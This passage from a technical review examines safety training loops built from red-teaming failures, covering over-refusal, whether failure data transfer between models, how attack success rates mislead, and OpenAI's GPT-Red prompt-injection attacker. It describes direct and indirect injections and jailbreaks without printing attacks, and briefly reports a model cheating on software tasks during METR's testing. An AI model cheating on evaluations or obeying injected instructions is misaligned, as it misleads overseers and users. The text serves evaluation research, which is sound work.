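The results also depend on which attacker finds the failures. Liang and colleagues collected 3,000 successful prompts with ARES and with each of three other adaptive attackers, then trained the language model in the same way on each set. Wrongful refusals ranged from 9% with the ARES prompts to 19% with prompts from an attacker called APRT. The ARES model was also the safest, so a higher refusal rate does not always bring more safety. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared random selection with three selection rules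 and found that, as the number of safety examples grew, the gains in safety became smaller and over-refusal noticeably increased. A loop that keeps adding its latest failures moves toward smaller gains and more over-refusal unless it also adds something to balance them.

Later rounds also have fewer and less useful failures to train on. When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired model again, the attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. At that rate, the limit of 15,000 attempts would yield about 645 failures instead of 4,000. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests that people could disagree about, and Liang and colleagues argue that training them away would mostly produce over-refusal. This is plausible, but they based it on reading the failures, not on a second round of training. The drop is also weak evidence that the repaired model resists other attacks, because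 both rates come from the same search.

ReSI, the loop by Zheng and colleagues described at the start, is a recent attempt to limit these side effects over several rounds. It compares each new version's helpfulness with that of the original model instead of the previous version, and allows a total loss of at most three percentage points on the validation prompts. A loss of two points would therefore be acceptable in one round but not in two.

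The table shows the results before and after training. X-Teaming is an attack that adapts over a conversation of up to seven turns, and ReSI did not train on it. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered in full.

| Model | Rounds accepted | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | X-Teaming attacks succeeding | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
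| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

These are large gains, and over-refusal even fell in two of the models. On X-Teaming, all four models ended up below 56.7%, the figure for GPT-5.6-Luna, which did best of the four frontier models in the comparison. The improvement on an attack from outside the loop is the most encouraging result, since a developer would want that from training on failures. Some forgetting remained, as Ministral lost about five points on a test of graduate-level science and three on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The loop checked neither test. Each result comes from a single training run, and the loop had used some of the harmless requests to choose between versions.

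The second round for Qwen shows why a check after each round is useful. After a trial with 1,022 examples, the H-CoT attack succeeded 16% of the time. After full training with 4,092 examples, it succeeded 26% of the time, and the model scored six points below the original on following instructions. Zheng and colleagues rejected this version, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and got a model that passed, with an H-CoT rate of 4%. More failures did not make the model safer here, but the mixture and the number of training steps had also changed, and the rise from 16% to 26% amounts to only five of the 50 test prompts.

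It is harder to tell how much the failures or the repetition contributed. Safin-1's accepted version trained on requests from WildJailbreak and none of the three attack programs' attacks, yet H-CoT's success rate still fell from 82% to 6%. For DeepSeek, the three accepted rounds used 8,400 examples each. A single round with 25,200 examples would have shown whether attacking the updated model added anything beyond more data. ReSI did better than A3 on every safety test and model, but it also searched over several training methods, while A3 used one.

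In A3, forgetting was severe enough on a second model, Llama 3.1, that the agent made general data 85% of the training mixture. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding safety examples to a model's general training from the start instead of fine-tuning a finished model. If they are right, part of the harm from repeated rounds comes from when the training happens rather than which examples the loop selects.

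### Separating selection from volume, diversity and mixing

A common design trains one model on a small selected set and another on the full set. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) does this with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Some show signs of refusing during the reasoning but then comply. A small classifier computes a refusal score from the model's internal activity, I during the reasoning and I′ at the end. The researchers selected the 700 examples with the largest drop, I − I′, from 40,000.

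For two small models, training on those 700 examples lowered the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from about 32% to 5% for one model and 3% for the other. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered it to 2.5% and 1%. Using the selected set evidently takes much less training, but the paper's main comparison doesn't include a set of 700 random examples. A random set might have done nearly as well if this kind of safety training needs only a few hundred examples.

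*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (November 2026) provides the missing control by comparing five ways of choosing 1,200 examples from one collection, including random choice, with identical training settings. The rule that added examples covering new features of a model's internal activity, adjusted for text length, gave the lowest rate of unsafe answers on five of six benchmarks. Volume and mixing cannot explain this result, but the rule selects for coverage and ignores whether the model failed.

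Random selection can be a weak baseline. *DataRx* (2026) studies developers who fine-tune a model for another task and mix in safety data to keep it safe. Attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 59% of the time with random examples from the public BeaverTails collection, and 14% of the time with examples that DataRx selected as critical for safety. On another model, Mistral, attacks still succeeded 62% of the time with selected examples. A plausible selection rule, such as choosing the longest responses, could make safety worse.

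Random selection was a stronger baseline in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. The experiment kept the prompts, starting model, number of labels and amount of training the same, and varied only which pairs of answers a judge compared. Selecting pairs by the model's uncertainty took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection, with no consistent gain in harmlessness. It did prevent occasional collapses in one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Gemma's scores on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average with random pairs and varied enormously between runs, but hardly changed with selected pairs. Because of that variation, comparing a single run of each method could have shown almost any difference between them.

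None of these rules selects failures as such. For that, the design of Kaushik and colleagues carries over well. In the running example, the loop found 181 failures, of which 180 were role-play prompts and one was an ordinary question. A developer could train copies of the model on four sets:

1. The 181 failures.
2. 180 role-play prompts and one ordinary question, drawn at random whether or not the model failed on them.
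3. 181 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool.
4. 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool.

Every prompt would get a suitable answer from the same source, and every copy of the model would get the same general data and the same tuning effort. A difference between the copies trained on the first two sets would then come from selecting failures, and a difference between those trained on the second and third would come from the change in the mix of prompts. The fourth set matters because the loop needed 1,000 tests to find its 181 failures. If 1,000 random prompts train a safer model than those failures do, the search was not worth running, even if each failure is a good example.

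The same approach would answer the questions that A3's baseline left open. Training on a random tenth of the generated prompts would show the effect of keeping the worst tenth, and applying A3's mixing and tuning to the worst tenth would show how much of the gap came from those steps. Each copy would need several training runs, and tests that include both harmless requests and attacks from outside the loop. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Kaushik and colleagues includes a test set from outside the loop, and its models answered questions about Wikipedia.

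## Whether data selected with one model help another

Developers often replace their models but can keep a collection of failures for much longer. The model whose behaviour determined what went into the collection is its acquisition model, and a different model later trained on it is a successor model. The collection addresses the acquisition model's weaknesses, but the successor may have different ones.

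Suppose the developer in the running example trains a new model from scratch, and it fails on 3% of ordinary questions, 2% of role-play prompts and 50% of prompts in the rarely used language. It would fail on 3,380 prompts in the pool, of which 180 (5%) would be role-play. But 180 of the 181 failures saved from the old model are role-play prompts, so training on them would mostly address a problem the new model hardly has.

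Reuse can also fail because the corrected responses stored with the prompts don't suit the new model, or because the training recipe (settings such as the learning rate and the share of general data) damages the model. An experiment that changes the prompts, responses and recipe together can't show which one caused a bad result.

### Early experiments with text classifiers

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace ran the basic experiment in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018), before today's large language models. They used three text classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which works from word counts, and two small neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. Each classifier served as an acquisition model, starting from the same random seed set, 2.5% of the pool, and then choosing more examples. All three then served as successors, training on each of the three selections and on random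 samples of the same size. The results are averages of ten runs, each with a new seed set.

The table shows some of the accuracies when the classifiers chose by uncertainty and had labels for 20% of the pool.

| Successor and task | Random data | Selected by the SVM | Selected by the CNN | Selected by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, positive or negative film reviews | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
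| LSTM, subjective or objective statements | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| CNN, types of question | 76.1% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On the film reviews, the LSTM did worse with data selected by the other models than with random data, and even the data it selected itself didn't help. On the statements, the LSTM's own selection helped, but the other models' selections made it worse. On the question types, the CNN did better with either of the other models' selections than with its own.

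Across all four tasks and three selection rules, data that a classifier selected for itself beat random data in 60.9% of cases, while data selected by another model did so in 37.5%. Much of this shortfall came from the LSTM. In the published results for uncertainty sampling, data selected by another model beat random data in only 2 of 16 cases when used to train the LSTM, compared with 18 of 32 when used to train the SVM or the CNN.

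Data selected with one model consistently helped another on a different task, finding names in text. On the larger of two collections, one model scored 77.6 with randomly selected data, 79.1 with data selected using that same model, and 78.7 with data selected using another model.

These experiments concern only the choice of inputs. People supplied the labels, which were equally correct for every model, so the experiments had no equivalent of a corrected response that suits one model but not another.

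### Why related models can share data

A later study, *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023), found fewer problems when the models were similar. It tested every transfer from one model to another among three similar pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, using three selection rules and four text collections. The researchers ran each of the 72 combinations 20 times and compared average performance as the training set grew to 1,500 examples.

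| Training data | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's selection | 40 of 72 | 15 | 17 |
| Another model's selection, ignoring the first 500 labels | 56 of 72 | 11 | 5 |
| The model's own selection | 25 of 36 | 9 | 2 |
| The model's own selection, ignoring the first 500 labels | 33 of 36 | 2 | 1 |

So changing models lowered the share of clear successes by about 14 percentage points, whether or not the early labels counted.

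To explain when transfer works, Jelenić and colleagues measured how differently two models choose. Their acquisition sequence mismatch compares the batches that models A and B select at each step:

ASM = (1/T) Σₜ (1/|Bₜ|) min Σᵢ d(aᵢ, bᵢ)

T is the number of steps and |Bₜ| is the number of examples in each batch at step t. The calculation pairs every example aᵢ from one batch with an example bᵢ from the other, using the pairing that gives the smallest total distance. The distance d compares the average meaning of the words in the two texts, so models that select different sentences with similar content get a low mismatch. Two models can end up with the same dataset and still have a high mismatch if they selected its parts at different times.

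Datasets transferred better when the mismatch was lower, but the relationship was weak, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.38 on the four collections. The selection rule affected the mismatch more than the pair of models did. BADGE, which combines uncertainty and diversity, had the lowest mismatch, and only 2 of its 24 transfers were worse than random selection, compared with 11 of 24 for uncertainty alone.

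Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the three models draw roughly the same boundary between classes. BADGE picks examples from all along the boundary at every step. Uncertainty sampling picks them from one patch at a time, and different models start with different patches. With enough labels, the patches cover most of the boundary, which would explain why uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after the first 500 labels. If the same holds for safety failures, an attacker that exploits one weakness at a time would produce data specific to its target unless the search ran for a long time.

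### Selecting with one language model and training another

Recent experiments with larger models are encouraging about the choice of training inputs, although they tested ordinary skills rather than safety. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, generated eight types of exercise from neuroscience papers and measured how much training on the other types helped or hurt each one. Some effects were large. On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average type of exercise with critiques of research methods lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by 9.7 percentage points.

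They then used the measurements from Qwen3-32B to choose exercises for four smaller Qwen3 models. The chosen mixture beat an equal mixture of all exercise types in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 4.4 points on average. Repeating the measurements on each smaller model raised the gain to 6.5 points, so the larger model's measurements provided about two thirds of that benefit. The measured effects also had a correlation of 0.88 between Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B, a model from another developer. The correlation was much lower, at 0.28 to 0.55, when the exercises came from medical abstracts, although that collection was also smaller.

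Individual examples selected with one model can also help another. *Learn More, Forget Less*, a 2025 paper on selecting data by their effect on a model's parameters, found that examples selected with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved larger Qwen models, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3-8B.

Neither method selected examples because a model had failed on them. Siboni and Rostami measured which exercises taught a skill, and that seems to depend mostly on the exercises themselves. A failure filter selects the examples one model gets wrong, and those depend more directly on the model.

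### Whether the next model fails on the same prompts

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested whether failures recur in assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. An adaptive search generated natural questions, and a judge looked for answers that were unfaithful to the transcript or incomplete. The researchers ran the search separately on three OpenAI models, then gave each question that one model failed to the other two. The table compares the failure rate in a new search with the rate on questions that another model had failed.

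| Questions | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search on the model itself | 5.2% | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Failed by GPT-5.2-chat | – | 51% | 54% |
| Failed by GPT-4.1 | 20% | – | 53% |
| Failed by GPT-4.1-mini | 17% | 33% | – |

The first column of figures is relevant to a developer moving to a stronger model. At least 80% of the weaker models' failures did not recur on GPT-5.2-chat, so most of them would be poor examples of what it still gets wrong. But retesting them would still be a more efficient way to find its failures, since finding 100 would take 500 to 600 questions, compared with about 1,900 in a new search.

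Some of the recurrences may be errors by the judge, which can misread the same question twice. About 15% of the failures it reported in a validation test were false alarms. Some of the non-recurrences may be chance, because a model can fail a question once and answer it correctly the next time. The comparison doesn't include how often a model fails its own failed questions when asked again, so it can't separate chance from a real difference between models.

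Models from different developers also failed many of the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B failed 44–67% of the questions, depending on which model had supplied them, and all five models failed the same 11.8% of all the questions.

Attacks designed to produce harmful answers transferred much less in Mitra (2026), *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. A search program evolved a varied archive of attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed each archive on the other three. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks produced harmful answers on the generation they were evolved against, compared with 1.4–7.9% on another generation.

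The archives also contain attacks that never worked, so these figures are not the share of successful attacks that also work on another model. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, that share is at most about 7%. In the Gemma 3 archive, 33.7% of attacks worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so the share would reach 7% only if every attack that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3.

Mitra also tested the original, unevolved harmful requests on Gemma 4. They succeeded 4.6% of the time, more often than the attacks evolved against any earlier generation (1.4–2.8%). The mix of harms differs between the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but evolving an attack against an older model seems to have given no advantage against Gemma 4.

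The mix of failures also changed. The success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, while that of misinformation attacks fell only from 80% to 53%. A developer who used Gemma 3's failures to select Gemma 4's training data would have included far too much cybercrime.

The paper used only three runs per model, and a larger judge confirmed 74% of the verdicts of "harmful" that it checked. The paper's first version counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. This made transfer look 6 to 16 times as common, because new models often answered old attacks, but usually harmlessly.

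Failures overlap more when the prompts haven't been tailored to a particular model. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested three models on the same 480 prompts. The average failure rate was 64.8%, and all three models gave unsafe answers to 200 prompts (41.7%). If the models had failed independently, all three would have failed on at most 27% of the prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. This suggests that failures overlap more between successive releases than between unrelated models.

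However, the overlap is far from complete. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides inputs into 625 kinds and reports that 28 produced failures in all five models tested, while 64 did so in only one. Its published counts cover only 489 of the 625 kinds, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

These results suggest that the request underlying an attack is worth keeping longer than the wording used to disguise it. Successive models may share a weakness on some subject, but the wording that exposed it in one model may not work on the next. A pipeline that stores only the final attack does not keep the request separate from its wording.

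### Whether the corrected responses still fit

Even when a stored prompt makes the new model fail, the stored response may not be the best one to train on. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected several answers to each instruction and trained each model on the answer to which it already gave the highest probability. On programming and mathematics, this beat training on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the experiment, by an average of 13.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and between 2.7 and 5.1 points for three other models. Because the most probable answer depends on the model, answers chosen for one release may fit the next less well.

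The data that suit a model best can also change with its size and the length of training. Dang, Just and Jia (2026, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*) trained models on either the most or the least probable of the available answers to each mathematics problem. After one pass through the data, models of every size did better on nearly all of ten tests when trained on the probable answers. After five passes, the models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters still did better with the probable answers, but the 7-billion-parameter model did better with the improbable ones on six tests and the 8-billion-parameter model on nine.

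The two papers are compatible, because Zhang, Dai and Peng made only one pass over the training data in their main experiments. Dang and colleagues reported each model's best checkpoint on each test, which may exaggerate some of the differences. Still, answers that suited a small model may limit a larger successor that trains for longer.

Letting the new model write its own corrected responses is an obvious remedy, but it can introduce another selection effect. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote refusals to harmful political prompts for its own training. With one attempt per prompt, 19.9% of the prompts had to be dropped because they yielded no usable refusal. These were presumably the prompts on which the model most needed training. A more persistent procedure left 0.2% without a usable response.

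Training on the more complete set reduced unsafe responses from 26.3% to 0.1%, but wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 74%. Zhang, Dai and Peng also found that answers from a trained copy of the same model were worse training data than the original answers, even though the copy's answers closely matched the model's habits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 29.4% with the copy's answers and 36.8% with the originals.

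Sometimes the developer changes what counts as a good response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 to refuse unsafe requests but trained its successor, GPT-5 Thinking, with safe completion, which rewards answers that are as helpful as possible within the safety rules. Suppose a stored example pairs a question about a hazardous chemical with a flat refusal. The prompt may still be useful for the new model, but the refusal would teach the behaviour the developer has decided to replace.

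### When the recipe is at fault

Training settings chosen for one model can harm another. In the work on A3, the automated agent described earlier, Zhang and colleagues chose settings by hand for a simple baseline on Qwen-2.5-7B. When they used the same settings to train Llama-3.1-8B, its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. Most questions on that test have ten answer choices, so Llama was doing little better than guessing.

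A3 could train Llama without such a collapse after choosing new settings, including 85% general data instead of the baseline's 15%, so the final score alone doesn't show that the safety examples were harmful to Llama. The safety gain on Llama was small, just over two percentage points on sycophancy, because so little of the training went to the safety examples. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether those examples came from Qwen's failures or Llama's own, so the experiment shows that the settings transferred poorly but not whether the data did.

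The training recipe can also distort a comparison between datasets without causing a visible collapse. Developers often test datasets on small models before training a large one. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), dataset rankings from small models trained at standard learning rates had a rank correlation below 0.75 with those from a large model. Training the small models on the same datasets at much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92. A developer who tests old safety data on a new model at a single, unsuitable learning rate could therefore reject data that would have helped.

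### Carrying a safety dataset to the next release

A developer can find out which stored prompts are still relevant by running them on the new model. If that model has already trained on the old dataset, however, passing may mean only that the training worked, and deleting the prompts it passes could bring the failures back in a later model trained from scratch. Testing a version not yet trained on the dataset avoids this problem, although the prompts may still have entered its earlier training through public collections.

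One answer per prompt is also too few to decide which prompts to delete, because a model that still occasionally fails on a prompt will usually pass a single test.

The old collection can't reveal new weaknesses. In the example at the start of this section, the failure rate on ordinary questions rises from 1% to 3%, which adds 1,800 failures to the pool. The saved data contain only one ordinary question, so rerunning all 181 prompts would almost certainly miss the change. The developer needs a new search or a random sample to find it.

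Prompts that still make the new model fail may need new responses that follow the current rules and suit that model. The developer then has to adjust the training recipe again and check the model's responses to harmless requests and its general skills. If the developer stores the original request, the final attack, the corrected response and the name of the acquisition model separately, any one of them can be replaced without discarding the others.

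Recurrence rates don't establish whether the old failures are worth training on. Training on a prompt that the new model already handles well may still help to preserve that behaviour, and training on one that it fails may teach it little more than to recognise one way of disguising a harmful request. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as future work even the simpler question of whether failures found on one model predict another's.

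A developer could use the design of Lowell and colleagues to test directly whether an old model's failures help a new one. It would train copies of the new model on the old model's failures, on the new model's own failures and on random prompts. The three sets would be the same size, with responses written for the new model in the same way and settings tuned separately for each set. If the old failures did as well as the new ones, the developer could avoid much of the work of another search for training examples. If they did no better than random prompts, the old dataset would be useful mainly as a regression test, a check that fixed problems have not returned.

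## Why failure rates measured inside the loop mislead

In the running example, the developer now trains the model on the failures the loop found. The failure rate on role-play prompts drops from 20% to 1%, and nothing else changes. The developer then runs another 1,000 tests in the loop's old proportions, 10% ordinary questions and 90% role-play.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
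|---|---|---|
| Loop's own tests | 18.1% | 1.0% |
| Loop's tests, weighted by expected use | 2.7% | 0.99% |
| Whole pool | 3.2% | 1.49% |

The failure rate measured inside the loop falls by a factor of 18, while the true rate falls by a factor of about two. The loop overstated the risk almost sixfold before training and understates it by a third afterwards, so the developer can't work out a correction factor in one round and apply it in the next. The pool still contains 1,490 failures, and about a third of them (500) are in the rarely used language that the loop has never tested.

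The weighted rate, which still leaves out the rare language, also exaggerates the improvement. It falls by 63%, while the true rate falls by 53%.

The failure rate measured inside the loop can also rise while the model gets safer. Suppose the next round happens to find a failure in the rare language early and moves 90% of its tests to that language. About 45% of the tests would then fail, compared with 18.1% in the first round, even though training has halved the true rate.

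### What an attack success rate estimates

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this number as an estimate of an underlying probability, which they call α. To define α, a developer has to specify a threat model with three parts:

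- **Success criteria:** exactly which responses count as unwanted. The judge is only an approximation of these criteria.
- **Goal distribution:** the mix of harmful requests that the claim is about. The list of test prompts stands in for it.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows, controls and can spend.

The developer also has to decide how to combine several attempts at the same request into one result. Counting a request as a success if any of 50 attempts works gives a different α from counting only the first attempt.

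Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability well (measurement validity). They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison valid, because the survival periods would still differ.

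Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the lower rate used one response per request, while the other used 392, eight at each of 49 settings for how randomly the model chooses words. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with equal numbers of attempts, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under most settings. The more random settings mainly raised the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

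In another check, a Llama 2 model received 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but it suggests that the jailbreak added little.

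Some of those 160 requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A safety loop that starts from such a list would count some harmless, helpful answers as failures.

None of this affects red teaming that aims only to show that a weakness exists, because one reproducible failure is enough, however the attacker found it.

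### The same test before and after training

When a developer runs one pipeline before and after training, whether the two failure rates are comparable depends on what the developer repeats.

Replaying the saved failures makes the training look most effective. The old model failed on all of them, so its failure rate is 100% by construction. Suppose the old model fails on each role-play prompt in one attempt out of five, rather than failing on a fixed fifth of the prompts every time. If the developer sent it the 180 saved role-play prompts again, it would fail on about 36. The rate would fall from 100% to 20% without any training. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A fair replay needs new answers from both the old model and the new one.

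A new search avoids that problem and measures how often this attacker, with this budget, succeeds against this model. That is a reasonable way to compare resistance to one attacker. It doesn't give a failure rate in use, because the attacker moves to different requests when the model changes. Also, if the attacker learned its methods on the old model and transfers them to the new one, some of the apparent improvement may come from its lack of practice against the new model.

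Even with the same prompts, the judge may treat the two models differently. If a judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of good answers, the expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge tends to miss failures in one system and raise false alarms on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe way of responding by Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this error with other models. Safety training changes how a model words its refusals, so a developer should check the judge's accuracy separately on answers from before and after training.

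### GPT-Red and its own attacks

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, shows how these questions arise with a production model. OpenAI trained this language model to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from an app's developer. In an indirect injection, the attack is in material the target model reads through a tool, such as an email or a web page.

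GPT-Red learned to attack through self-play, training at the same time as a varied set of defending models. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and still completing its original task, so refusing everything earns no reward. Each training scenario specifies what counts as success and what the attacker controls, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email. OpenAI therefore wrote down much of the threat model that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for.

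By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

This is a large improvement against a strong attacker, but the same attacker supplied both the training data and the test. Experiments by Yun and colleagues showed that a model can resist the attack method it trained on and remain vulnerable to others. GPT-Red is probably less narrow than their attackers because it had to beat many different defenders. OpenAI also measured success in scenarios that it kept out of training, so GPT-5.6 can't have passed by memorising them, but the attacker in those scenarios was still GPT-Red. GPT-Red can adjust an attack after seeing a reply, but OpenAI doesn't describe training it further against the finished GPT-5.6.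 An attacker trained against that model would be a harder test.

OpenAI's other tests give very different rates for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, includes results for known injection attacks. OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red in August, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the rates for indirect injection.

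| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connected apps | 0.0% |
| GPT-Red, direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | 3.77% |
| Stronger versions of known attacks, through search and function calls | 9.0% |

GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeed about 75 times as often as its direct ones. The 0.05% failure rate on direct attacks would badly mislead a developer building an agent that reads email. Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had the lowest failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks (2.94%) but the highest on the search and function-call test (10.3%).

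The rates for GPT-Red are also averages per attempt, found by dividing successful attacks by all queries to the defending model, but a persistent attacker can try many times. At 3.77% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of at least one success. At 0.05%, 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance. These calculations assume that every scenario is equally vulnerable. If a few scenarios account for all the failures, more attempts would add little in the others, and the average doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated this way.

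One of OpenAI's results does compare GPT-Red with human attackers. The test used a copy of the arena from a public competition on indirect injection (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and human red-teamers in 13%. These are shares of scenarios, so they aren't comparable with the per-attempt rates above, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give how many attempts each side made. The result is good evidence that GPT-Red can attack in unfamiliar settings, but the target was GPT-5.1, an older model. To find out whether training on GPT-Red's attacks protects GPT-5.6 from people, human red-teamers would have to attack GPT-5.6.

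Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks suggest that the protection is real but uneven. An early version of GPT-Red discovered these direct injections, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time against Sol. That upper limit is still 200 times the average success rate of GPT-Red's direct attacks, so the average can be very low even if Sol is much more vulnerable to one kind of attack.

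Outside testing of Sol has addressed questions other than prompt injection. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had previously tested in the same agent set-up. Its estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts, which shows that an independent tester also has to define success before a rate means much. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. TechRepublic concludes that independent tests are still needed to establish how well the injection results carry over to other applications.

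### Tests made from one model's failures

A collection of failures is an appealing test set because ordinary tests reveal little about a model that already passes most of them. However, such a set is harder for the model that produced the failures than for other models. Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 language models and four datasets of language questions.

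Phang and colleagues used a filter called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the text, deletes the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until it finds few more to delete. They ran the filter with each of 18 models in turn, then scored fully trained versions of all 18 on every filtered test.

Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for every model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would score about 33%. But the ranking of the models depended on which model was used as the filter. Almost every model dropped several places on the test built with its own pretrained version, and none rose.

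Some of the instability is noise, since a few answers can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But noise alone would have moved some models up on their own tests. Phang and colleagues saw a similar effect with questions that people had written to fool RoBERTa: most models scored at chance, and RoBERTa scored markedly below it. The stronger filters also kept more examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models came to depend on the most doubtful labels.

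The developer in the running example would have this problem when replacing the model. The replacement described in the previous section fails on 2% of role-play prompts and 3% of ordinary questions. On the 181 saved failures, it would fail about four times, or 2%, compared with 100% for the old model, so it would look fifty times safer. Over the whole pool, it is slightly worse, with 3,380 failures compared with the old model's 3,200.

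Some of OpenAI's regular safety benchmarks similarly consist of difficult conversations built around cases that existing models handled poorly, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic. For GPT-5.6, it also estimated error rates on ChatGPT traffic. It drew a uniform random sample of the past conversations it was free to use, replaced GPT-5.5's last answer in each with one from Sol, and had an automatic labeller check the new answers.

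The two methods gave opposite trends for disallowed sexual content. On the difficult benchmark, the failure rate fell from 5.6% for GPT-5.5 to 5.2% for Sol. On the sampled conversations, it rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. The evidence for opposite trends is weak, because the benchmark difference is tiny and OpenAI tested the rise with a lenient significance test that didn't correct for checking many categories. Still, a developer with only the benchmark would have seen no sign of the increase, and Sol's benchmark failure rate was about 75 times its rate in the sampled conversations.

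A later release produced the opposite disagreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), the share of unsafe responses on a hard simulated test about self-harm rose from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for the new version of Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase in online experiments. The test may exaggerate a problem that ordinary users rarely meet, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a rare problem. OpenAI said it would investigate.

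### Searching for a better score

Measuring many versions of a model and keeping the best creates another bias, even when every test starts out fair. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a large experiment of this kind from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten problems in small models, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection. Five agents worked on each problem and shared their results. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

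The score covers three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculates the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

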